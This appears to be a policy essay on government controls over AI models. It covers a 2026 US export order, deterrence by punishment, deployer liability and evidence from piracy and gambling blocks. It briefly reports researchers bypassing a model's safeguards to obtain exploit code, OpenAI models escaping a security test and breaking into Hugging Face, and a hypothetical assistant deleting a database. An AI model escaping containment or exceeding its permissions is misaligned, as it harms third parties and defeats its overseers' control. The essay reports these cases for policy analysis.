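The United States imposed its most drastic access control so far on American models. Its June 2026 export order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, three days after their release. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on June 12 and covered every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

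According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often.

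On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and access to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The Commerce Secretary wrote that the company no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Most of what is publicly known about the reason for the order comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger. The government may also have feared abilities that the Amazon report didn't demonstrate. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension did almost nothing to keep the reported ability from attackers, who could get it from a model the order didn't cover.

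The episode supports part of the gatekeeper argument, since one letter to one firm ended access worldwide within hours. It also illustrates Kraakman's condition about detection. A firm can refuse customers only on grounds it can check, and Anthropic couldn't check nationality, so the order cut off everyone. Business and government customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy, according to *Sovereign by necessity*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Such controls would let companies apply the next order more precisely, but they would have to collect identity details from millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

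### What happens to lawful users

Blocking websites has often cut off legitimate ones too. A federal court struck down the Pennsylvania law that Zittrain had examined in 2004, after providers trying to block fewer than 400 sites had cut off more than a million innocent ones. Italy's Piracy Shield, which the country's communications regulator has run since February 2024, has the same problem. Holders of live sports rights submit the domain names and IP addresses of pirate streams, and providers must block them within 30 minutes. In October 2024 the system blocked a Google domain that delivers files from Google Drive, and many Italians could not download their own documents for several hours. In *90th Minute* (2025), Raffaele Sommese and colleagues found that the system had blocked hundreds of legitimate sites, while pirates kept streaming from new addresses.

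Much of this damage comes from haste. A football match loses its value in two hours, so Italy allows almost no time to check a block. A block on an AI service could usually wait a few days while somebody checked what else shares the address, and the affected firms could appeal. Blocking by domain name from a reviewed list would avoid most of the errors in Pennsylvania and Italy.

Such care doesn't help people who lawfully use what is blocked, and open-weight models have many lawful users. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, the three most used in October 2026 were all Chinese (何, *美議員籲推平價AI工具 抗衡中國開源技術擴張*, 2026). Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen (Washington Examiner, *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*, 2026). Smalley reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker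 of the coding tool Cursor were using Chinese models for customer help, programming and inventory. Even the congressmen investigating them acknowledged that such models can offer competitive abilities at lower cost and with more room to customise (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

Some of these uses protect people. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face. The safeguards of closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigation, so the company ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This let it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days, without sending sensitive data outside the company. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) cites the case as a reason not to ban foreign open models outright.

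The House committees draw the opposite lesson from companies' wide use of these models. They compare the models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American carriers kept buying after official warnings because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. On this view, a ban is cheapest before companies have built products around the models, and becomes more expensive each year. The comparison is fair on cost, but a ban on weights would mostly affect the firms that obey it, because weights can't be found and removed the way a radio mast can. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted on Slashdot, called a complete ban impossible because the weights are freely available, and thought it might also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech.

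The case for access controls is therefore much stronger for some targets than for others. Blocking a nudify service does the public little harm, even if some people get around the block, because the service has few lawful users. Its customers also have to return to it for each new picture. GLM-5.2 has many lawful users, and anyone who means harm can keep a copy, so a similar order would mainly burden hosts like Hugging Face.

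## The case for punishing harmful use

Once people have copied a model's weights to thousands of private computers, no order to a developer, hub or internet provider can remove those copies. The state can still prosecute someone who uses a copy to hurt another person, and that offender is often in the same country as the victim even when the developer is in Hangzhou. A teenager who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate, for example, usually lives in the same town. Because the harm also happens in that country, the police have a victim, evidence and jurisdiction without needing another government's help.

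Laws against harmful use apply wherever a model comes from and however its developer released it. A law against fraud covers a fraudster who uses Kimi, ChatGPT or a telephone, and lawmakers don't have to rewrite it when a new model appears. Such laws also don't restrict companies that use Chinese models for customer service or programming.

### "Regulate use, not models"

Some investors and open-source developers have made punishing harmful use a general principle for AI policy. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares AI to a hammer. Someone who injures a person with a hammer is liable for the injury, but lawmakers don't write special rules for making hammers. Lawmakers treated the internet in much the same way. They didn't regulate the technical protocols that carry web pages and email, but people who broke the law online were still liable.

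Perault adds that most harmful conduct is already illegal, with no exception for AI. In his view, rules on development cost start-ups more than they cost large companies, and they don't change whether a fraudster is liable. He would rather train prosecutors to build cases involving AI and help agencies share information. He wrote this for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has a stake in the outcome because it invests in technology start-ups.

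Another argument is that developers can't prevent misuse. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who compared a model's creator to the developer of a web browser or a calculator. Howard thought that if the law made creators liable for misuse, only big businesses with large legal teams could build general-purpose tools. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* cites the US Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake reviews, which did not target the companies that make the models. A spammer and a real customer may ask a model for exactly the same text, so no safeguard could reliably refuse one and help the other.

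The hammer comparison works better for fake reviews than for viruses. A hammer injures one person at a time, but a single misuse of explosives can kill many people, so governments control who makes and sells them. The worry about start-ups is also much weaker if duties fall only on the largest developers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose rules of that kind, which would apply to large AI companies rather than to particular models or uses.

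"Regulating use" can also mean punishing people who cause harm or imposing duties on everyone who uses AI in a sensitive field, even if nothing goes wrong. Howard wanted rules for AI in health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* quotes, with approval, the criticism that rules based on use often end up far broader in scope. A testing rule for the most capable models binds a handful of companies, while a rule for AI in health care could bind every clinic. Punishing harm avoids this problem because most users don't have to do anything to comply.

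The dispute in the United States is also narrower than it sounds. The International Center for Law & Economics reviewed state AI bills in *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble* and found that most do not regulate how AI systems are built.

### When does the threat of punishment deter?

The standard economic model of deterrence comes from Gary Becker's 1968 article, which Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, reprinted. Becker treats an offence as a choice. People compare what they expect to get from the offence with what they could get by spending their time and money on something else. In the simplest version, a person offends when

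G > p × f

Here G is the gain from the offence over the best lawful alternative, p is the chance of conviction, and f is the punishment expressed in money, including what the offender would pay to avoid prison.

In the formula, doubling the chance of conviction (p) has the same effect as doubling the penalty (f) on someone who is indifferent to risk. A person who dislikes risk responds more to a heavier penalty, and a person who enjoys it responds more to a higher chance of conviction. Police and courts cost money, whereas a larger fine costs the state almost nothing. Becker noticed the awkward consequence that, if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few severely.

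Raising penalties may do little to deter AI misuse, because the chance of conviction may be tiny. Suppose a fraudster can gain $2,000 by imitating someone's voice with AI, the chance of conviction is 1 in 1,000, and the punishment is as bad as losing $100,000. The expected punishment is $100, so the fraud pays. Doubling the penalty raises the expected punishment to only $200. The penalty would have to exceed $2 million to deter this person, and few offenders own that much. But if the police raise the chance of conviction to 3 in 100, the expected punishment is $3,000 even at the old penalty, and the fraud no longer pays.

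Either the chance of being caught or the penalty would have to rise more than twentyfold. A chance of 1 in 1,000 can rise that much, but a penalty that is already severe usually can't. Better detection needs trained investigators, though, and may need more surveillance.

All this assumes that offenders know the odds of being punished, which they rarely do. Increasing the penalty won't deter someone who is sure of getting away with it. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, argues that people respond to the risk they perceive, and that the perceived certainty of punishment matters most. Tyler also reports researchers' view that deterrence is a costly way to achieve small gains in compliance.

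Smaller mistakes about the chance of being caught matter too. *Optimal Sanctions When Individuals Are Imperfectly Informed About the Probability of Apprehension* (Bebchuk and Kaplow, 1992) compares two policies with the same expected penalty of 10. Half of the people guess the chance one percentage point too low, and the other half guess it one point too high.

| Policy | True chance | Penalty | Expected penalty for those who guess low | Expected penalty for those who guess high |
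|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch few, punish heavily | 2% | 500 | 5 | 15 |
| Catch more, punish lightly | 10% | 100 | 9 | 11 |

Suppose somebody would gain 7 from the offence and underestimates the chance of being caught. That person offends under the first policy but not under the second. For people who overestimate the chance, a heavy penalty can deter them from things worth doing. A journalist who tests a model for bias, or an artist who makes a parody, may be unsure what the law covers and give up. The second policy's advantage depends on people's errors shrinking, relative to the true chance, as that chance rises. Bebchuk and Kaplow thought this plausible but called for research to test it.

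A companion paper, *Optimal Sanctions When the Probability of Apprehension Varies Among Individuals*, shows that the maximum penalty can also be a bad choice when some offenders are much harder to catch than others. A skilled offender who runs a model at home and posts through a VPN is much harder to identify than a teenager who uses a nudify website under his own name, so a penalty heavy enough to deter the skilled offender would mostly fall on teenagers.

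In *Deterrence*, a review of criminological research, Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. One reason may be that people can lose their friends, reputation or job after an arrest, whatever sentence follows. One study in the review found that longer sentences for gun crimes had no deterrent effect, which gives lawmakers reason to doubt that adding years to a sentence because the offender used AI would deter misuse. Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that governments may gain more from investing in detection than from raising penalties. They add that widely publicised cases can deter others by making punishment seem more likely.

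### Four things a state could punish

User offences differ in how early they apply. A state can wait until harm results, or it can punish people for creating the material, possessing a tool or its output, or merely using a foreign service.

| What the law punishes | What the police need | Cost in privacy | Who else may be at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful result, such as a fraud or a published fake nude | A complaint, then a trail to the offender | Low, because a search follows a particular complaint | Few people, if the law defines the harm well |
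| Creating the material, even if nobody else sees it | The maker's device or the service's records | Higher, because the evidence is in private files | People who made something for themselves |
| Possessing a tool or its output | A search of the device | High, because there may be no victim to point to a suspect | Researchers and safety testers |
| Using a foreign service | Records of what people visit or install | Highest, because the police must watch everybody | Every ordinary user |

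Laws that punish results are the easiest of these to enforce, because victims usually have a reason to report the crime. They still need careful drafting. Curl and Rozenshtein report that federal courts blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because the laws were broad enough to discourage parody and satire.

If creating the picture is itself an offence, the police can act before it spreads and need not prove who posted it. But the person in the picture may never learn that it exists, so the offence is unlikely to be detected unless somebody finds the file. If the maker used a foreign service, the police may also be unable to get the records.

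Britain has gone further for child sexual abuse images. Section 72 of its Crime and Policing Act 2026, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, makes it an offence to possess, make or supply a thing "made or adapted" for creating them. The published text still marks the section as "prospective", meaning that it is not yet in force. The maximum sentence is five years, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The wording seems to cover a model trained for this purpose but not an ordinary image model that somebody could misuse. Without that limit, millions of people with image software on their computers might be breaking the law.

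The same Act lets border officers require people to unlock their devices if they are reasonably suspected of carrying child abuse images, and makes refusing an offence. Parliament accepted that intrusion for material that has no lawful use, and only at the border. It treated tools that make adults appear naked differently. The British government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* lists making, adapting and supplying them as offences, but not possessing them. The new tool offences apply to companies as well as individuals, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026), which dates the Act's final approval to April 29.

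Punishing people just for using a foreign service is hardest to justify. Someone who asks a Chinese chatbot for help with homework harms nobody, so nobody complains, and the police would have to monitor connections or inspect devices to detect it. Even employers, who own the computers their staff use, struggle to enforce such bans. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. A ban could also discourage people from reporting crimes they came across on the service, because they would have to admit to using it.

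Bans on companies are more practical because companies keep records that officials can inspect, but few companies would have used the models to commit crimes.

### Sharing responsibility with deployers

Many people use AI only through a product in which a company has connected a model to data and tools. Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web publishing system Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the choices that made the harm possible. He holds users responsible for deliberate misuse, and developers for testing and the decision to release. A hub is responsible for what it tells people about a model's origin and for its security checks on files. The deployer, who builds the product, is responsible for what the model can reach and do.

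Suppose a company's AI assistant deletes a customer database. The model produced the command, but it ran only because somebody had let the assistant delete data without human approval. Buytaert compares this with drink-driving in the United States, where drivers must obey alcohol limits and many states also hold a bar liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

Curl and Rozenshtein divide responsibility similarly, based on who could have prevented the harm most easily. They would hold deployers responsible for design flaws and foreseeable failures, and users for sophisticated misuse that a deployer could not reasonably have anticipated. This helps with foreign models because the deployer is often a domestic company with assets and records, even if the developer has neither in the country. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, companies that deploy modified models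 in the EU are also liable under the revised product liability directive, but liability does little about non-commercial misuse. Someone who runs a model at home to defraud strangers is both deployer and user, so there is no separate deployer to hold liable.

Buytaert's principle allows some rules for developers. He supports testing duties. He would also let a government block a release if it had clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or similarly catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger instead of moving access to another country. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that level of danger, though he expected one to.

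### Offenders whom punishment misses

The threat of punishment deters people who believe it, and a prison sentence can stop a fraudster from finding more victims. But punishment comes after the first victims have been harmed, and it helps less when the harm can't be reversed. A bank can often refund a stolen payment, but a court can't make classmates forget a picture or undo an epidemic. Victims also suffer the losses first and may have to go through slow, expensive legal proceedings to recover anything. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that relying heavily on lawsuits after the event would leave poorer victims undercompensated.

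Offenders who expect to escape punishment are harder to deter, but running a model in private doesn't hide the whole crime. A fraudster must still contact victims and collect their money, and someone who wants to humiliate a classmate must show the generated picture to others. Banks, phone companies and social networks often handle these steps and keep records of them. If governments also let victims sue, as Curl and Rozenshtein suggest, offenders may face a claim even when prosecutors are too busy to act. None of this helps much when an offender uses anonymous accounts and takes payment in cryptocurrency.

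Punishment does little to deter offenders who are abroad themselves. If the person who broke into South Korea's banks works from a country that won't hand over suspects, p is close to zero, and Korea could double the sentence with little effect. In such cases Curl and Rozenshtein see more value in controls on chips and cloud computing, which don't require anyone to find the user. But those controls can't stop a criminal abroad who already has a copy of the weights and a machine to run them on. By then, the victim's country can do little except strengthen its own defences.

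## Do blocked users stop or move? Evidence from piracy

Supporters of access controls and supporters of punishing users disagree first about whether people who lose a source stop or move to another. Supporters of access controls expect most people to give up once forbidden material becomes harder to get, while supporters of punishment expect the people who do harm to find another source within days. Some of the best measurements come from film piracy, because market-research companies pay volunteers to let software record their browsing, so researchers can follow the same people before and after a block.

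### Three waves of blocks in Britain

*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compares three sets of court orders against pirate video sites in the United Kingdom. In spring 2012 the courts ordered six internet providers, with a combined 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular pirate site. The providers had to block 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The blocks stopped the providers' customers from reaching particular sites but did not remove any films from the internet.

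For the 2014 wave, a tracking company supplied the monthly visits of 24,620 people over seven months. For the earlier waves, the company could release only averages under its privacy policy. These covered ten groups of at least 200 people each, ranked by how much they had used the blocked sites.

Nearly everyone in the country faced the blocks, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users. A block affected someone who had visited those sites 50 times a month far more than someone who had never visited them. If heavy users' visits to Netflix rose faster than light users' after a block, and the two groups had followed the same trend before it, the block probably caused the difference. This is a form of difference-in-differences, which estimates an effect by comparing changes in more and less affected groups.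 Netflix was growing quickly in those years anyway, but that growth raised both groups' visits, so the comparison removes it.

In the raw figures for 2014, the 122 heaviest users of the blocked sites went from 1.0 to 3.2 monthly visits to paid streaming services, while people who had hardly used the blocked sites went from 1.5 to 2.2.

The study tracked two kinds of pirate source that the orders did not block. Torrent sites help people copy a film from one another's computers, while cyberlockers store the film on their own servers. The first row of the table gives the fall in visits to the blocked sites. Each percentage below it is the extra change in a person's visits for each monthly visit they made to the blocked sites before the block.

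| Visits to | 2012 (1 site) | 2013 (19 sites) | 2014 (53 sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked sites | Down 80–95% | Down 80–90% | Down 88% |
| Other torrent sites | Up 0.2% | Up 0.7%, but the rise began before the block | Down 1.2% for all other pirate sites |
| Other cyberlockers | No clear change | Down 1.4% | Included in the row above |
| VPN sites | Up 1.1% | Up 4.5% | No clear change |
| Paid streaming services | No lasting change | Up 1.3% | Up 1.0–1.7% |

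After the single block of 2012, people turned to other pirate sites and to VPNs, and paid services made no lasting gains. Former users of the blocked sites increased their use of paid services by 8% after the wider blocks of 2013 and by 7 to 12% after those of 2014. These increases were small in absolute terms. The 2014 rise amounted to one extra session per person every four to six months, though the researchers estimated that it brought paid services 44,000 to 60,000 more subscribers in Great Britain.

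Some of these results are less certain than others. Under a stricter statistical test, the 2013 gain for paid services just misses the usual threshold for significance. Heavy users' visits to other pirate sites had begun to fall slightly before the 2014 block, so Danaher and colleagues make no claim about how much of the drop the block caused.

The 2012 counts also leave the amount of movement unclear. The heaviest group made about 220 fewer monthly visits to The Pirate Bay and only about 22 more to other torrent sites. But one visit can lead to ten downloads or none, and some of the lost visits may have gone to copies of The Pirate Bay at addresses not on the researchers' lists. The study is therefore more reliable on the direction of the change than on d, the share of users who moved.

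### The cost of finding another source

Danaher and colleagues considered two reasons why blocking many sites might work when blocking one doesn't. The first is that a pirate who loses a favourite site has to find another, learn how it works and risk downloading malware. If only one site is blocked, most of its users already know another. When 19 are blocked together, fewer people know one that is still open, and a paid service starts to look like less bother. The second is fear, since users who see many sites blocked may think the authorities have become stricter about piracy in general.

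The 2013 results favour the first explanation. Fear should have reduced visits to every kind of pirate site, but visits fell only at cyberlockers. Several of the blocked sites were link sites, which hold no films but direct people to films on cyberlockers. Blocking them made cyberlockers harder to use but didn't affect torrent sites, which don't depend on those links. The argument works by elimination and rests on ten group averages, so the search-cost explanation is likely but not proven.

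*Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) studied the closure of kino.to, a link site with 79% of the visits in Germany's pirate streaming market. Users who already knew other pirate sites moved to those sites more than people who had used only kino.to did. The latter group visited cinema websites slightly more often.

### Removing the files or removing the links

Police seized the pirate site kino.to on June 8, 2011. Aguiar and colleagues compared 5,000 German internet users with 15,000 in France, Italy and the UK, who were unlikely to be affected. Over the six months after the closure, kino.to's former users made about 27% fewer visits to pirate sites on average. The fall was steepest in the first five weeks. A replacement, kinoX.to, opened about a month after the raid, and visits to pirate sites partly recovered but stayed below their earlier level. There was no measurable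 gain for lawful services.

The formula for the net cut in harm, b × (1 − d × r), gives a rough estimate of displacement from these figures. If visits to pirate sites stand for harm, kino.to's share b is 0.79 and the cut is 0.27, so d × r is about 0.66. Roughly two-thirds of the piracy that the closure removed therefore moved to other sites. The true figure is probably higher, since kino.to must have had more than 79% of its own users' visits to pirate sites.

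The closure also drew attention to piracy. Among Germans who had never used kino.to, those who clicked on news about the raid increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%. This group had only 100 people, but the increase came mainly from articles that named other pirate sites or told readers they faced no legal risk.

The closure of Megaupload, a huge cyberlocker, had a different result. Danaher and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5 to 8.5% afterwards. Megaupload had stored more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material. When those files vanished, links to them on other sites stopped working, and anyone who wanted to replace the service had to gather and upload the films again. Within days, two rivals also stopped letting people download files that others had uploaded, and more followed.

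Kino.to held little except links. A German court counted at least 1.3 million, and fewer than 1% led to storage that the site's owners controlled. The films stayed where they were after the site closed, so a competitor needed only a new list of links. Aguiar and colleagues cite research on a similar link site, where the typical film or episode had 48 alternative links.

The Brazilian police raided MegafilmesHD in November 2015. It too was a link site, with about 60 million visits a month and an easy-to-use Portuguese interface. In a working paper, *From Bootleg to Binge*, Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025) followed 2,557 people from three months before the closure to three months after. The site's former users made 20% more visits to rival link sites than they otherwise would have and spent 61% more time there. They also made 6% more visits to Netflix. So closing a single site can increase the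 use of lawful services even when the films stay online.

The paper's averages suggest that total piracy fell. Before the raid, the average person in the panel spent 57 minutes a month on MegafilmesHD and 28 on other link sites. Afterwards, they spent 1 minute on MegafilmesHD and 49 on the others. The other sites gained about two-fifths of the time MegafilmesHD lost, and part of that growth would have happened anyway, because people who had never used MegafilmesHD were also visiting link sites more. However, the tracking software ran only on personal computers, so it missed anyone who moved to a phone.

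Two differences may explain why use of lawful services rose in Brazil but not in Germany. MegafilmesHD had reached 40% of the Brazilian panel, against 17% for kino.to in Germany, so a larger share of people had to change their habits. Netflix also dominated Brazil's subscription market by 2015, but it didn't reach Germany until 2014, three years after kino.to closed.

### Later blocks, and who gets round them

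TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* reports that the leading research group later repeated its British method in two larger countries, India and Brazil. In India, blocking 380 sites in 2019 raised visits to lawful services by 8.1%, and blocking 173 more in 2020 raised them by 3.1%, with no significant move to other pirate sites. In Brazil, blocking 174 sites in 2021 raised visits to paid services by 5.2%, but visits to unblocked pirate sites rose as well. Users may therefore still move to other pirate sites even when many are blocked at once.

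Blocks can also reduce piracy without helping lawful sellers. Reis, Godinho de Matos and Ferreira (2024), in *Controlling digital piracy via domain name system blocks*, worked with a telecoms company in a country where officials could have pirate sites blocked in batches without going to court. Internet traffic fell significantly among affected households, but their use of the paid lawful alternatives in the study did not rise. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* reports that the sample covered 100,000 subscribers and that traffic fell without a noticeable rebound among people who had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. Uploads fell more than downloads, perhaps because some households had switched to pirate streaming, which needs no uploading. If so, the drop in traffic may overstate the drop in piracy.

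Searches for "VPN", "proxy" and "DNS" jumped when those blocks began and returned to normal after a few months, by which time people determined to get around the blocks had probably learned how. *The Impact of DNS Blocks on Digital Piracy Activity* (Reis, Godinho de Matos and Ferreira, 2017), an earlier version of the research, found that more BitTorrent users stayed active in districts where such searches were common, and that the blocks worked less well in homes with teenagers. In the MegafilmesHD study, men, people in professional jobs and residents of the biggest cities moved to rival sites more than others did. Those comparisons are tentative because the researchers tested many groups, some of them small.

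Blocking looks more effective when people report their own behaviour. The *Consumer survey on online copyright infringement 2018* (2018), from Australia's Department of Communications and the Arts, found that 46% of those who had met a blocked site said they gave up, 19% looked for a lawful source and 15% looked for a free unlawful one. Fewer than 1% said they had got round the block. A year later that share was 16%, according to ACS's *Piracy is a lifelong habit that starts at 12*, while the share who gave up had barely changed. Such a jump suggests that the answers depend heavily on how the survey asks, or on the few hundred people who had met a block. People who gave up on one blocked page may also have kept pirating elsewhere.

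Legal supply may have reduced piracy in Australia more than blocking did. The share of film viewers who used any unlawful source fell from 49% in 2015, the year Netflix arrived, to 28% in 2023, according to TorrentFreak's *Four-in-Ten Aussies Pirated Content in 2023, Overall Online Consumption Up 6%* (2024). Australia was also blocking pirate sites for part of that time, so the survey can't separate the two causes.

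Suppliers adapt too. Italy's Piracy Shield had blocked 10,918 IP addresses and more than 42,000 domain names by June 2025. Sommese and colleagues found that one hosting company accounted for almost a tenth of those addresses, all in 15 small ranges, which suggests that pirates there switch to a neighbouring address after each block. The system had blocked no IPv6 addresses, which left pirates an open route. A separate analysis of network traffic, reported in TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests*, suggests that the system may still reduce illegal sports streaming.

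### Three months of data and film-industry money

The British estimates cover only three months after each wave, and Danaher and colleagues acknowledge that the gains could fade as people find other pirate sites and come to trust them. Brett Danaher told TorrentFreak that longer studies are hard to do because the number of people a tracking company can follow shrinks rapidly over longer periods. The kino.to study followed people for six months after the closure and found a partial return to piracy. An Italian study of more than two dozen sites also found a return to piracy, according to TorrentFreak. The evidence for lasting effects is thin, and a government that blocks a list of sites should expect to keep extending it.

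Danaher's group belongs to a research initiative at Carnegie Mellon University that takes unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade body and a leading promoter of site blocking. The gifts have come to several million dollars since 2012, recently at a rate of $1 million a year. The researchers say they work independently, and Danaher says the arrangement guarantees their right to publish whatever they find. They have published results that the studios can't have welcomed, including the finding that the 2012 block failed. But funding can influence which questions researchers ask, and the analysis is hard for outsiders to repeat because the company that supplied the British data is anonymous.

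The evidence that wide blocks increase lawful viewing comes mostly from the group that received film-industry gifts. Aguiar and colleagues, who had Portuguese public funding, found no such rise after the kino.to shutdown, and neither did Reis and colleagues in 2024, although lawful services were poor in both places at the time. The finding that wide blocks reduce piracy has better independent support, because Reis and colleagues saw the fall in a telecoms company's records. It is also more useful for AI, where governments want less harm and have no lost sales to recover.

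### What this means for blocking AI models

Piracy blocks work best when many sources close together and a good lawful substitute exists. Lawful substitutes for blocked AI services exist mainly for harmless users. Someone who loses a Chinese chatbot that helps with homework can quickly switch to an American or European one, which solves the problem if the government is worried about personal data going to China. Netflix may offer the film a pirate wants, but no lawful service should supply the fake nude picture of a classmate that a teenager wants or the cloned voice that a fraudster wants. A block can stop these people only by making such things too much trouble to get.

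Whether a regulator can block many sources at once depends on the kind of service. It could, for example, order internet providers to block dozens of nudify sites on the same day and add their mirror sites (copies at new addresses) each week. Many casual users might then give up rather than look for another site, though piracy blocks worked less well in some households, including those with teenagers.

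Blocking one host of a popular open-weight model is like closing kino.to, because any other host can load the same weights. Deleting the model from a hub would resemble the closure of Megaupload only if the hub held nearly all the copies. Companies all over the world have already downloaded GLM-5.2, so deleting it from a hub would leave many other copies. A hub may hold nearly all the copies of an obscure model that somebody has modified to make abusive images, so removing that model early could matter.

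A new chatbot is also easier to learn than a new pirate site, because most chatbots work the same way. Running a model at home takes more skill and better hardware, which is a serious obstacle for a schoolchild but a minor one for a criminal group. Publicity about a ban could have the same effect as the news about kino.to, by telling people who had never heard of a model where to find it.

The size of these effects is unknown, but a study could measure it. Researchers could apply the British method to South Korea's suspension of new DeepSeek downloads in February 2025, and improve on it by using people in neighbouring countries, who could still download the app, as an unaffected comparison group. To estimate d for ordinary users, they would need browsing and app records for the same people from a few months before the suspension to at least a year after it, covering rival chatbots, VPNs,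 downloads from model hubs and programs that run models at home.

It would reveal little about r, the harm done by those who move. The British panel of 24,620 people included only 122 of the heaviest pirates, and people who make fake nudes are presumably rarer and less willing to let a company record what they do. Counting victims would be better. Researchers could ask pupils the same questions each term, in countries that block nudify services and in similar countries that don't, starting before the first block. If the number of pupils who report fake pictures of themselves fell only where the services were blocked, the block would have worked, even if some users had moved to other services.

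## Can operators abroad be driven out? Evidence from online gambling

Most pirate sites are free, so the piracy studies measured how audiences move. An online casino depends more on others. It needs games from software firms, a way to take deposits, and customers who trust it to pay out their winnings. A government that can't arrest the owners may still be able to make its market unprofitable for them. Gambling is therefore a good test of whether a regulator can weaken a service business abroad.

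Governments have blocked gambling sites for years without learning much about the results. A search of four databases in the early 2020s found 14 publications on these blocks, half of them accounts of single countries. None evaluated whether blocking payments works. Two tested whether website blocks worked technically, which doesn't show whether people gamble less. In Greece, individual internet providers blocked between 22% and 100% of the addresses on the official list. Officials updated that list by hand and gave it to providers as a PDF. It contained duplicates, dead addresses and three sites unrelated to gambling. The list in Cyprus grew from 95 entries in February 2013 to 2,563 in April 2017.

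### Australia's campaign against offshore casinos

Licensed companies in Australia may take bets on sport and racing online, but nobody may offer Australians online slots, poker or casino games. The ban applies to operators anywhere in the world, but not to players. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) has enforced stricter rules since 2017. It investigates complaints, sends operators formal warnings and alerts regulators in their home countries. It can also pass directors' names to the border authorities, who may disrupt their travel to Australia. In November 2019 it began asking internet providers to block operators' sites.

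More than 65 companies had already pulled out when the regulator announced its first blocks, according to iTnews' *ACMA to force ISPs to block illegal offshore gambling sites*. ACMA (2025) reported that the total had reached around 220 services by October 2025. That is about 30 exits a year before blocking and 26 a year afterwards. The comparison is rough, because the earlier figure counts companies and the later one counts services, and the operators that were easiest to scare off probably left first. But the rates give no sign that blocking drove operators out faster than warnings and calls to foreign regulators had.

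The list of blocked sites grew from 1,455, as reported in The Straight's *ACMA blocks a dozen gambling websites*, to 1,564 by March 2026, according to Winston's *The ACMA blocks 8 new illegal online gambling websites* (2026). From April to June 2026 the regulator blocked another 187, about three times its average pace since 2019. These include alternate sites that operators set up to get round earlier blocks, according to ACMA's *Action on interactive gambling and gambling advertising* (2026). Twenty of the 187 addresses begin with the same casino's name, nearly all followed by a different number. Another address, nonbetstop.com, seems aimed at people who have used the national register, BetStop, to shut themselves out of licensed betting sites.

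The regulator also went to court, and in July 2026 a federal court imposed A$24.24 million in penalties over three online poker services, according to ACMA's *Federal Court sets $24 million in penalties for illegal online gambling services* (2026). The defendants, an Australian company and two individuals, were within the court's reach, but the case still took more than four years. An offshore company can more easily ignore a warning letter. *ACMA's offshore headache* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the parent of at least one casino warned in 2025 had already received several warnings.

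### Why the number of blocked sites is a poor measure

If a casino responds to a block by opening five copies of its site and the regulator blocks those too, the official count of blocked sites rises from one to six, though the casino may have kept most of its customers. A rising count can mean that the regulator is working faster, that operators are evading blocks more often, or both. The number of services that withdraw is more informative because those operators have left the market, but their customers may have moved to a rival.

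A better measure would apply the method of the piracy studies to visits or deposits at a casino and all its copies. Britain's regulator uses estimates of web traffic, but it often can't isolate the effect of one enforcement action because it takes several against the same site, as the Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling* acknowledges. Traffic estimates can also make a block look more effective than it is. A gambler who gets round the block with a VPN appears to be visiting from another country, so estimated domestic traffic falls even though the gambling continues.

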